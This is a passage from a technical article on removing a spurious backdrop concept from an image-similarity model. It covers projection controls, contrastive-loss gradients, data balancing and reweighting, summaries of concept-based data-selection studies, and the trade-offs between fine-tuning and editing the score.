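For projection, a better control than a random direction is to project out other concepts from the same dictionary that have similar readings in the same images. A random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of the squared length of a 4,096-entry embedding, so projecting it out changes almost nothing, and removing any real concept would seem to have a large effect by comparison. For CSIM, the equivalent control is to zero the same number of other concepts, chosen at random from those with similar total activation. If that also raised the score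 for stripes and solids to around 0.7, the choice of stripe concepts would explain little of the increase.

The other tests should include the same control. After a random direction is removed, a classifier should still find the wall about as easily as before, and labelled searches should not improve. One random direction may be unusual, so the designer should try many, perhaps a hundred, and check whether the effect of removing the real concept falls outside the range of effects from removing random directions.

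Comparing a method with a simpler one can be just as revealing. VS2 amplifies all the active concepts equally, and Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that this amounts to

$$a+\alpha\,(a-b_d)+\alpha\,(\hat a-a),$$

where $b_d$ is the autoencoder's constant vector, which is close to the average embedding, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When the reconstruction is good, the last term is small. The edit then mostly pushes each image away from the average, which a system could do without any concepts. The accuracy gains therefore don't show that the autoencoder's individual concepts are reliable controls, and a designer who wants to remove one of them still has to test that concept by itself.

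## Selecting fine-tuning data by concept to change the model

Roberts and colleagues suggest that a designer could choose fine-tuning data so that c1245, the contrast between garment and background, has less influence on similarity. They don't say which images to choose, and they didn't test the idea. The closest evidence comes from studies that selected training images by concept, but most of these studies trained classifiers, and most aimed to train on less data rather than to weaken a chosen concept.

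Fine-tuning alone doesn't remove an unwanted concept. PubMedCLIP, the version of CLIP adapted to radiology, still relied on text in the images after fine-tuning. The new data have to make the unwanted concept a poor predictor of the right answer.

### Why deleting the images doesn't work

If the fine-tuning data includes no photographs that show the wall, training does not penalize the model for relying on the wall.

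A simplified similarity model shows why. Suppose the score is a weighted sum over concepts,

$$s(a,b)=\sum_k w_k\,u_k^a u_k^b,$$

and training can change the weights $w_k$. Contrastive training, a common method for similarity models, compares an image $a$ with a match $p$ and a non-match $n$. One version of the loss, the number that training reduces, is

$$L=\log\big(1+e^{\,s(a,n)-s(a,p)}\big).$$

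The loss is small when the match scores well above the non-match. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=q\,u_k^a\,(u_k^n-u_k^p),\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(a,p)-s(a,n)}}.$$

A positive slope lowers the weight and a negative slope raises it. The factor $q$ is near 1 when the non-match scores far higher than the match. It is near 0 when the match scores far higher, so those triplets have little effect.

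If no training image shows the wall, its activations are all zero, so the slope is zero and the weight doesn't change. When the model is given studio photographs again, the wall counts as much as before. In a real network, concepts share weights, so the wall's influence could drift during training, but nothing would specifically reduce it.

### Choosing pairs for a similarity model

The slope for the wall depends on $u_k^n-u_k^p$, the wall's activation in the non-match minus its activation in the match. To lower the wall's weight, a designer needs matches that differ in the wall and non-matches that share it.

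Take image A again, the striped top with activations of 2, 1 and 2 for stripes, neckline and wall. All weights start at 1, and every other top has the same neckline. There are four kinds of triplet:

| Match | Non-match | Slope for the wall | Wall's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, no wall | Plain, same wall | 2 | Falls |
| Striped, same wall | Plain, same wall | 0 | Unchanged |
| Striped, no wall | Plain, no wall | 0 | Unchanged |
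| Striped, same wall | Plain, no wall | −0.0013 | Rises slightly |

In the first row, the match and the non-match both score 5. With a step size of 0.1, one step lowers the weight for the wall to 0.8 and raises the weight for stripes to 1.2. The match then scores 5.8 and the non-match 4.2.

The second row shows that a batch of photographs from a single studio doesn't help. The wall adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the loss. The last row resembles an ordinary catalogue, in which similar garments tend to share a backdrop. The slope is tiny because the stripes already separate the images, but it would be larger for garments that the model doesn't separate well.

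Training on two crops of the same photograph, as SimCLR and BarlowTwins do, has a similar problem because both crops usually show the same background.

A shop may already have the pairs it needs. A product number can link a studio photograph to a customer's picture of the same garment, and different garments from the same photo shoot provide non-matches with a shared backdrop. The concept dictionary can help find the non-matches whose scores the backdrop raises most, which are those with a large entry for c1245 in their explanation vector.

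If c1245 combines the colour of the wall with the colour of the garment, subtracting it removes some information about both. Training on matching pairs could also avoid this problem. The garment's colour stays the same within each pair while the wall changes, so training can in principle keep the garment's colour and reduce the influence of the wall.

The designer shouldn't use only triplets like those in the first row. Their slope stays positive however low the wall's weight gets, so the weight would eventually fall below zero. A shared wall would then count as evidence that two garments are different. If all four kinds of triplet are used in equal numbers, the downward push from the first row and the upward push from the last row cancel when the wall's weight reaches zero.

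Another risk is that some matching pairs are wrongly labelled as non-matches. If a shop lists the same shirt twice under different product numbers, training will push apart two pictures that should match. This risk is greatest for pairs that share a backdrop, because duplicate listings often come from the same photo shoot.

### Balancing a collection

Some training sets come as labelled images instead of pairs. Suppose a shop has 1,000 photographs, divided like this:

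| | Studio backdrop | No studio backdrop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Plain | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The backdrop predicts stripes fairly well. For two yes-or-no properties, the correlation is

$$\frac{400\times400-100\times100}{\sqrt{500\times500\times500\times500}}=0.6.$$

A classifier that used only the backdrop would be right 80% of the time. To remove the correlation, the designer can keep 100 photographs from each of the four groups. Using only the backdrop is then no better than guessing, but this discards 60% of the data.

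The same change affects contrastive training. Suppose two striped tops count as a match, and a striped top and a plain one count as a non-match. In the full collection, both images or neither show the studio backdrop in 68% of random matches and 32% of random non-matches. In the balanced collection, the figure is 50% for both.

Half of the photographs have the studio backdrop both before and after balancing. Concept support, the total activation of a concept over a training set, would therefore fall only in proportion to the size of the set. The important change is in how often the backdrop appears with each kind of garment, which a designer would miss by looking only at how often the backdrop appears overall.

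Reweighting achieves the same balance without discarding anything. Give each photograph in the two large groups a weight of 0.625 and each photograph in the two small groups a weight of 2.5. Every group then has a total weight of 250, and the weighted correlation is 0. A standard measure of how much information a weighted sample holds is

$$\frac{(\sum_i m_i)^2}{\sum_i m_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times0.625^2+200\times2.5^2}=640,$$

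where $m_i$ is the weight of photograph $i$. By this measure, reweighting is worth 640 equally weighted photographs, compared with 400 for the balanced subset.

However, only 200 photographs then account for half of the total weight. A large network could memorize them, after which they would have little further effect on training. Training on the subset relies just as much on the rare photographs but is quicker. If the budget allows, collecting another 300 photographs for each small group would be better than either approach.

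Both methods also depend on detecting the backdrop correctly. If the autoencoder missed it in 5% of the photographs that show it, the group recorded as striped without a backdrop would hold 120 photographs, including 20 that do have the backdrop. The smallest recorded group, plain with a backdrop, would hold only 95. If the designer kept 95 from each recorded group, a correlation of about 0.08 between stripes and the backdrop would remain. People could check the small groups by hand, since these have the most influence and contain few images.

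Balancing the data is difficult when the backdrop is linked to many other properties, such as sleeve length, brand and season. The backdrop and five other yes-or-no properties form 64 groups, some of which may be empty. A method that tracks thousands of learned concepts could help broaden the data without a label for every group.

### Selecting images by concept support

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, developed such a method. They used a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 concepts to describe the image patches that DINOv3 encodes, and took each concept's highest activation in any patch as its activation for the whole image. They then looked for a subset $S$ that makes this sum as large as possible:

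$$F(S)=\sum_c\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\in S}x_i[c]\Big).$$

Here $x_i[c]$ is the activation of concept $c$ in image $i$, so the inner sum is the concept's support in the subset. Because of the logarithm, each additional unit of support for a concept adds less to the outer sum. If the studio backdrop has a support of 80 and a bedroom wall has 20, an image with one more unit of studio backdrop adds about 0.012, while an image with one more unit of bedroom wall adds about 0.047. The method therefore favours images with concepts that are still rare in the subset as it adds to it.

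A rare concept may also come from an odd or unusable image. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues give a candidate extra credit for concepts that appear in similar images:

$$\tilde x_i[c]=x_i[c]+\beta\sum_{t:\,i\in N(t)}a_{ti}\,x_t[c].$$

The set $N(t)$ holds the three images most like image $t$, and $a_{ti}$ measures the similarity between images $t$ and $i$ relative to the other two neighbours of $t$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this local support. An image that represents a small group of similar images gets more extra credit than an isolated image, which gets little. The method uses $\tilde x$ in place of $x$ in the sum and adds images one at a time, which guarantees that $F$ reaches at least 63% of its highest possible value.

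The most relevant test used Waterbirds, an image collection in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 classifier on each subset and measured worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. They also used Spawrious, a similar collection of dog breeds. The table compares their method with the best of ten others, including random selection.

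| Images kept | Waterbirds: best other method | Waterbirds: concept support | Spawrious: best other method | Spawrious: concept support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.0% | 68.6% | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 68.3% | 72.7% | 74.3% | 73.5% |
| 30% | 70.4% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 75.3% | 72.3% |
| 70% | 79.1% | 79.8% | 76.7% | 73.8% |

With 10% of the Waterbirds images, selecting by concept support gave worst-group accuracy 7.6 points higher than the best competing method and 16.3 points higher than random selection. But training on the whole collection gave 80.1%, higher than any of the subsets.

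On Spawrious, the method did not lead at any of the five sizes. This may be partly due to the choice of $\beta$. The researchers used 0.05 for both collections, but with no local support the method would have scored 76.1% on Spawrious at 10%, higher than every other method tested. The Waterbirds result at 10% depends less on this setting, since all seven values they tried gave at least 65.4%.

The results were also mixed on collections without a planted background cue. With 10% subsets, the method scored highest on NABirds, a collection of North American bird species, at 42.9% against 39.7% for the next-best method. On Stanford Cars it scored 23.9%, below another method's 26.0%.

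### How much of the gain comes from balance

Zhang and colleagues ran a useful control to find out why their Waterbirds subset worked. In a random 10% subset, only 4.0% of the images went against the usual pairing of bird and background. In theirs, 18.8% did, even though the selection rule doesn't use background labels. They then drew random images in the same numbers from each of the four groups:

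| 10% subset | Images against the pattern | Worst-group accuracy | Correct on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Random, with matched groups | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Concept support | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |

The last column is the share of birds that the classifier still recognised after the researchers replaced the background in four ways. This is the most direct measure of reliance on backgrounds. Matching the groups accounts for about 92% of the improvement over ordinary random selection on this measure, and about 70% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy.

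Simple balancing may therefore provide most of the benefit if a designer already knows that the backdrop is the problem and can label it. Concept-based selection is more useful when nobody knows which cue to balance.

The choice of images within each group also mattered. With the same group sizes, choosing images that were hard to classify reduced worst-group accuracy to 52.2%, while choosing easy ones gave 64.0%. Filling a small group with the hardest examples could cancel all the gains from balancing.

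The contribution of the learned concepts is less clear. When the researchers used the same selection rule with ordinary DINOv3 features, worst-group accuracy with 10% of the images was 68.0%, almost the same as with concepts. The gap was larger with more images, at 3.5 points with 30% and 3.9 points with 50%. On NABirds, the gap was 8 points with 10% of the images.

### Adding a concept to make the model ignore it

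One NABirds example fits the account of training given above. Some photographs show a bird in a person's hand. The "hand" concept was active in only 160 of the 23,929 training images, spread over 108 kinds of bird. A random 10% subset contained 20 of these images, each showing a different kind of bird. The subset Zhang and colleagues chose contained 60, covering 50 kinds.

Accuracy on test images with a strong "hand" activation rose from 28.6% to 51.4%. Heatmaps suggested that the classifier trained on the new subset relied mainly on the bird, while those trained on other subsets relied more on surrounding objects such as the hand. Including more images with hands thus seems to have made the classifier rely less on hands, because they were no longer associated with only a few species. A shop could do the equivalent by photographing many kinds of garment against the studio wall, and the same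 kinds elsewhere.

To see whether this held more widely, the researchers compared each concept's support with its support in 1,000 random subsets of the same size. They then measured accuracy on the test images in which each concept was strongest. Accuracy improved for all groups of concepts, but much more for those whose support had increased. This links concept support to the model's behaviour, although some of the difference may be because rare concepts had more room to improve.

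Increasing the support of rare concepts isn't enough to improve accuracy. When the researchers selected images only for the rarity of their concepts, those concepts became 8.2 times as prominent, but accuracy on NABirds was 33.1%, compared with 35.6% for random selection. Their full method reached 42.9%, but only 37.9% without local support.

Users also can't instruct the method to make the backdrop matter less. It reduced the support of common patterns such as skies, waves and trees, so it might also keep fewer images with a common studio wall. But it doesn't check whether the wall appears equally often with striped and plain tops in the images it keeps. A designer could try measuring the wall's support separately for each kind of garment, so that adding an image with the rarer combination produces a larger gain, though nobody has reported testing this.

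All these experiments concern classifiers. Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing a similarity model when they trained CLIP from scratch on subsets drawn from 12 million captioned images. With 30% of the images, their method ranked the correct caption first for 24.7% of the test pictures, compared with 22.3% for the best competing method. With 10%, their method scored 3.7% and a competing method scored 3.9%. They didn't try to remove a chosen concept from the resulting embeddings.

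### Matching a target and changing the data over time

A designer may have a good sample of the data the system should work on, such as pictures customers have uploaded. *Matched Data, Better Models* (Das, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDM, a method that estimates how concepts are distributed in such a collection and selects training data with a similar distribution. On DataComp-medium, a benchmark for filtering captioned images, SDM came within 1% of the best results while using less than a fifth of the computing time of the leading approach.

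SDM was also the strongest competing method on Waterbirds at 10% in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. For a shop, the choice of target would matter most, because if the target collection pairs striped tops with studio walls, a faithful match will reproduce the problem. Even a target with the right share of studio walls may not help if the method matches each concept's total but not its combinations with other concepts.

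Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, choose a new subset for every pass through the data. Their score for image $i$ at pass $t$ is

$$\alpha(t)\,\text{Rep}(i)+(1-\alpha(t))\,\text{Div}(i)-\lambda\log(1+n_i(t)).$$

$\text{Rep}$ is higher for images with common concepts, $\text{Div}$ is higher for images with rare ones, and $n_i(t)$ is the number of times training has already used the image. The weight $\alpha(t)$ falls over time, so training starts with common concepts and moves towards rare ones. The last term prevents a few high-scoring images from appearing in every pass. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy equal to or better than training on all the data, at more than twice the speed.

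The method was designed to speed up training, and two of its details could hinder a designer who wants to weaken a backdrop's influence. $\text{Rep}$ divides the value of each common concept by the number of classes in which it occurs, so a backdrop that appears in only one class, the kind most likely to mislead a classifier, keeps its full value. The method also allows a final stage of training on the full collection, which would bring back any correlation the earlier selection had weakened. The designer should leave out that stage or reweight its images.

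Concept-based selection can also strengthen a concept. Shi et al. (2026) identify the internal features that a language model needs for a task, then fine-tune the model on the examples that activate those features most. Reversing this rule wouldn't weaken an unwanted concept in the same way, because choosing the images that activate the wall concept least is nearly the same as deleting every image that shows the wall.

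### How concepts change during fine-tuning

Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning*, tried to make a classifier rely less on the background and more on the object. They studied tiger recognition in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Their method generates pictures of possible concepts and, following Kim and colleagues, rates each concept by the share of tiger images for which moving the network's internal values towards the concept raises the "tiger" score.

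Two concepts related to the tiger's colours each scored 0.66, and a blurry background concept scored 0.62, so the background seemed to matter almost as much as the tiger. The researchers generated 100 tiger images based on the two colour concepts and fine-tuned GoogLeNet on them. Both colour concepts then scored 1.0, and a concept described as "whiskers" appeared. Accuracy stayed similar, at 65.6%.

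Taparia and colleagues conclude that the classifier now relies only on the tiger. The scores they discuss don't fully support this, because they give new values for the colour concepts but not for the blurry background. Each concept is scored separately and several can reach 1.0 at once, so a rise in one doesn't imply a fall in another. They also don't report comparing the result with fine-tuning on 100 ordinary tiger pictures, which might have had the same effect.

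The "whiskers" concept may not have been new to the network either. In another experiment with the original GoogLeNet, the researchers' method started from the word "zoo" and ended with striped orange animals that had whiskers. Fine-tuning may only have made the concept easier to find.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) is a broader study of three vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers fine-tuned each model on two tasks, recognising 200 species of bird and eight types of blood cell. They used CLIP-Dissect to name individual neurons before and after fine-tuning, and counted how many different names appeared in each layer.

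After fine-tuning, the late layers generally had fewer distinct concepts. Fine-tuning on blood cells increased the share of neurons labelled with colours and textures and reduced the shares for objects, activities, and animals and plants. Fine-tuning on birds increased the share for colours, and the share for animals and plants rose only slightly. Dorszewski and colleagues describe this as a shift towards concepts relevant to the task, in which some irrelevant concepts are lost.

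The changes differed greatly between models. DINOv2 changed least, and hardly at all on birds, though its accuracy there was the highest, at 87%. CLIP changed much more and reached 80%. A backbone that already does well on a shop's garments may therefore keep most of its concepts after ordinary fine-tuning, including the backdrop. That makes the choice of pairs more important, because the backdrop is unlikely to disappear by itself.

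These concepts are names for single neurons, not directions in a dictionary. The researchers also counted only neurons with relatively reliable names, which were fewer than half of the neurons in each layer. A concept could lose its named neuron but still be represented by a combination of other neurons. The study shows that fine-tuning rearranges concepts, but not that the model stops using a concept when its name disappears.

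### Finding the concept again

Because fine-tuning can move concepts, a designer shouldn't use the old dictionary to check whether the backdrop's influence has fallen. In the toy example, the background direction is $(0.6,0,0.8)$, and two units of wall add $(1.2,0,1.6)$ to an embedding. Suppose fine-tuning moves the wall to the direction $(0.6,0.8,0)$, so that it now adds $(1.2,1.6,0)$. The old direction gives a reading of

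$$0.6\times1.2+0\times1.6+0.8\times0=0.72.$$

The wall's contribution is as long as before, although the reading from the wall has fallen by 64%, from 2 to 0.72. For two such images, the dot product of their wall contributions still adds 4 to the images' dot product.

The designer therefore has to train a new autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's embeddings and find the backdrop concept again. One way is to run the same photographs through both models and look for new concepts that activate in the same pictures as the old c1245. The designer can then check what each candidate represents by looking at the crops that activate it most.

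If no match is found, the model may have stopped representing the backdrop as one concept, or the autoencoder may have divided it differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can perform alike without reproducing the same features, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show which explanation is right. If c1245 often fails to reappear in new autoencoders trained on the original model, its absence after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model's representation changed.

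Comparing the size of a concept's explanation entry before and after fine-tuning can mislead, because fine-tuning may rescale all the scores. A fairer comparison uses triplets with a striped top in front of a wall as the query, another striped top without the wall, and a plain top in front of the same wall. The share of triplets in which the striped top ranks higher means the same thing for both models and doesn't require a concept dictionary. The other tests of a removal also need repeating, on images that weren't used for fine-tuning.

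To test whether selecting data by concept made the difference, the designer can fine-tune another copy of the backbone on the same number of randomly chosen pairs, with the same settings. If both fine-tuned models rank the triplets equally well, the improvement came from training on garments in general, not from the selection.

### When to retrain and when to edit the score

Editing the similarity score takes much less work than retraining the model, because the backbone stays the same. Retraining requires suitable pairs, time on a graphics processor, new embeddings for the whole catalogue and a new dictionary. Selecting the data is a small part of this work. Zhang and colleagues ranked 12 million images in about 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor, but they needed four high-end graphics processors to train each CLIP model on the results.

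An edit is also easier to undo, especially if the system applies it only when it computes a score. After retraining, the operator can go back only if they kept the old model and all its embeddings. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so a query from the new model can search only new embeddings, and a large catalogue may need two complete indexes during the changeover.

Fine-tuning a backbone changes every system that uses its embeddings. This helps when the same backdrop distorts a company's search, recommendations and duplicate detection, but it is a drawback when photo editors use the same model to find matching backdrops, or when users should be able to turn the removal on and off.

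Removing a concept's contribution from the similarity score is easier to check than fine-tuning because everything else stays fixed. If a search for white shirts gets worse, the designer can restore the concept and see whether the results recover. Fine-tuning changes many concepts together, so the same decline could come from a change in how the model treats the backdrop, from forgetting, or from a gap in the training data.

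Retraining is more attractive when the dictionary has no clean entry for the concept, or when the backdrop is spread over many directions. To train on pairs, the designer only has to say which pictures should match, without naming a direction. This training can also reduce the effect of lighting or framing that changes along with the backdrop, even if nobody has identified these as problems.

An option between the two is to leave the backbone frozen and train a single matrix to transform its embeddings, using the same balanced pairs. This takes less compute than full fine-tuning. The operator could apply the matrix to stored embeddings without processing the photographs again, and could discard it if the results were poor. Full fine-tuning might still do better, because a matrix can't separate a garment from its backdrop where the frozen embedding has mixed them nonlinearly.

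For a shop with one search engine and a fairly clean backdrop concept, editing the score is the sensible first step, and the results help the shop decide whether to retrain the model. If removing the backdrop improves the matches but some of its influence remains, the shop has a reason to collect pairs and fine-tune. If the edit clearly removes the backdrop's influence and the matches don't improve, the backdrop probably wasn't the main problem, and retraining the model to ignore it is unlikely to be worthwhile.
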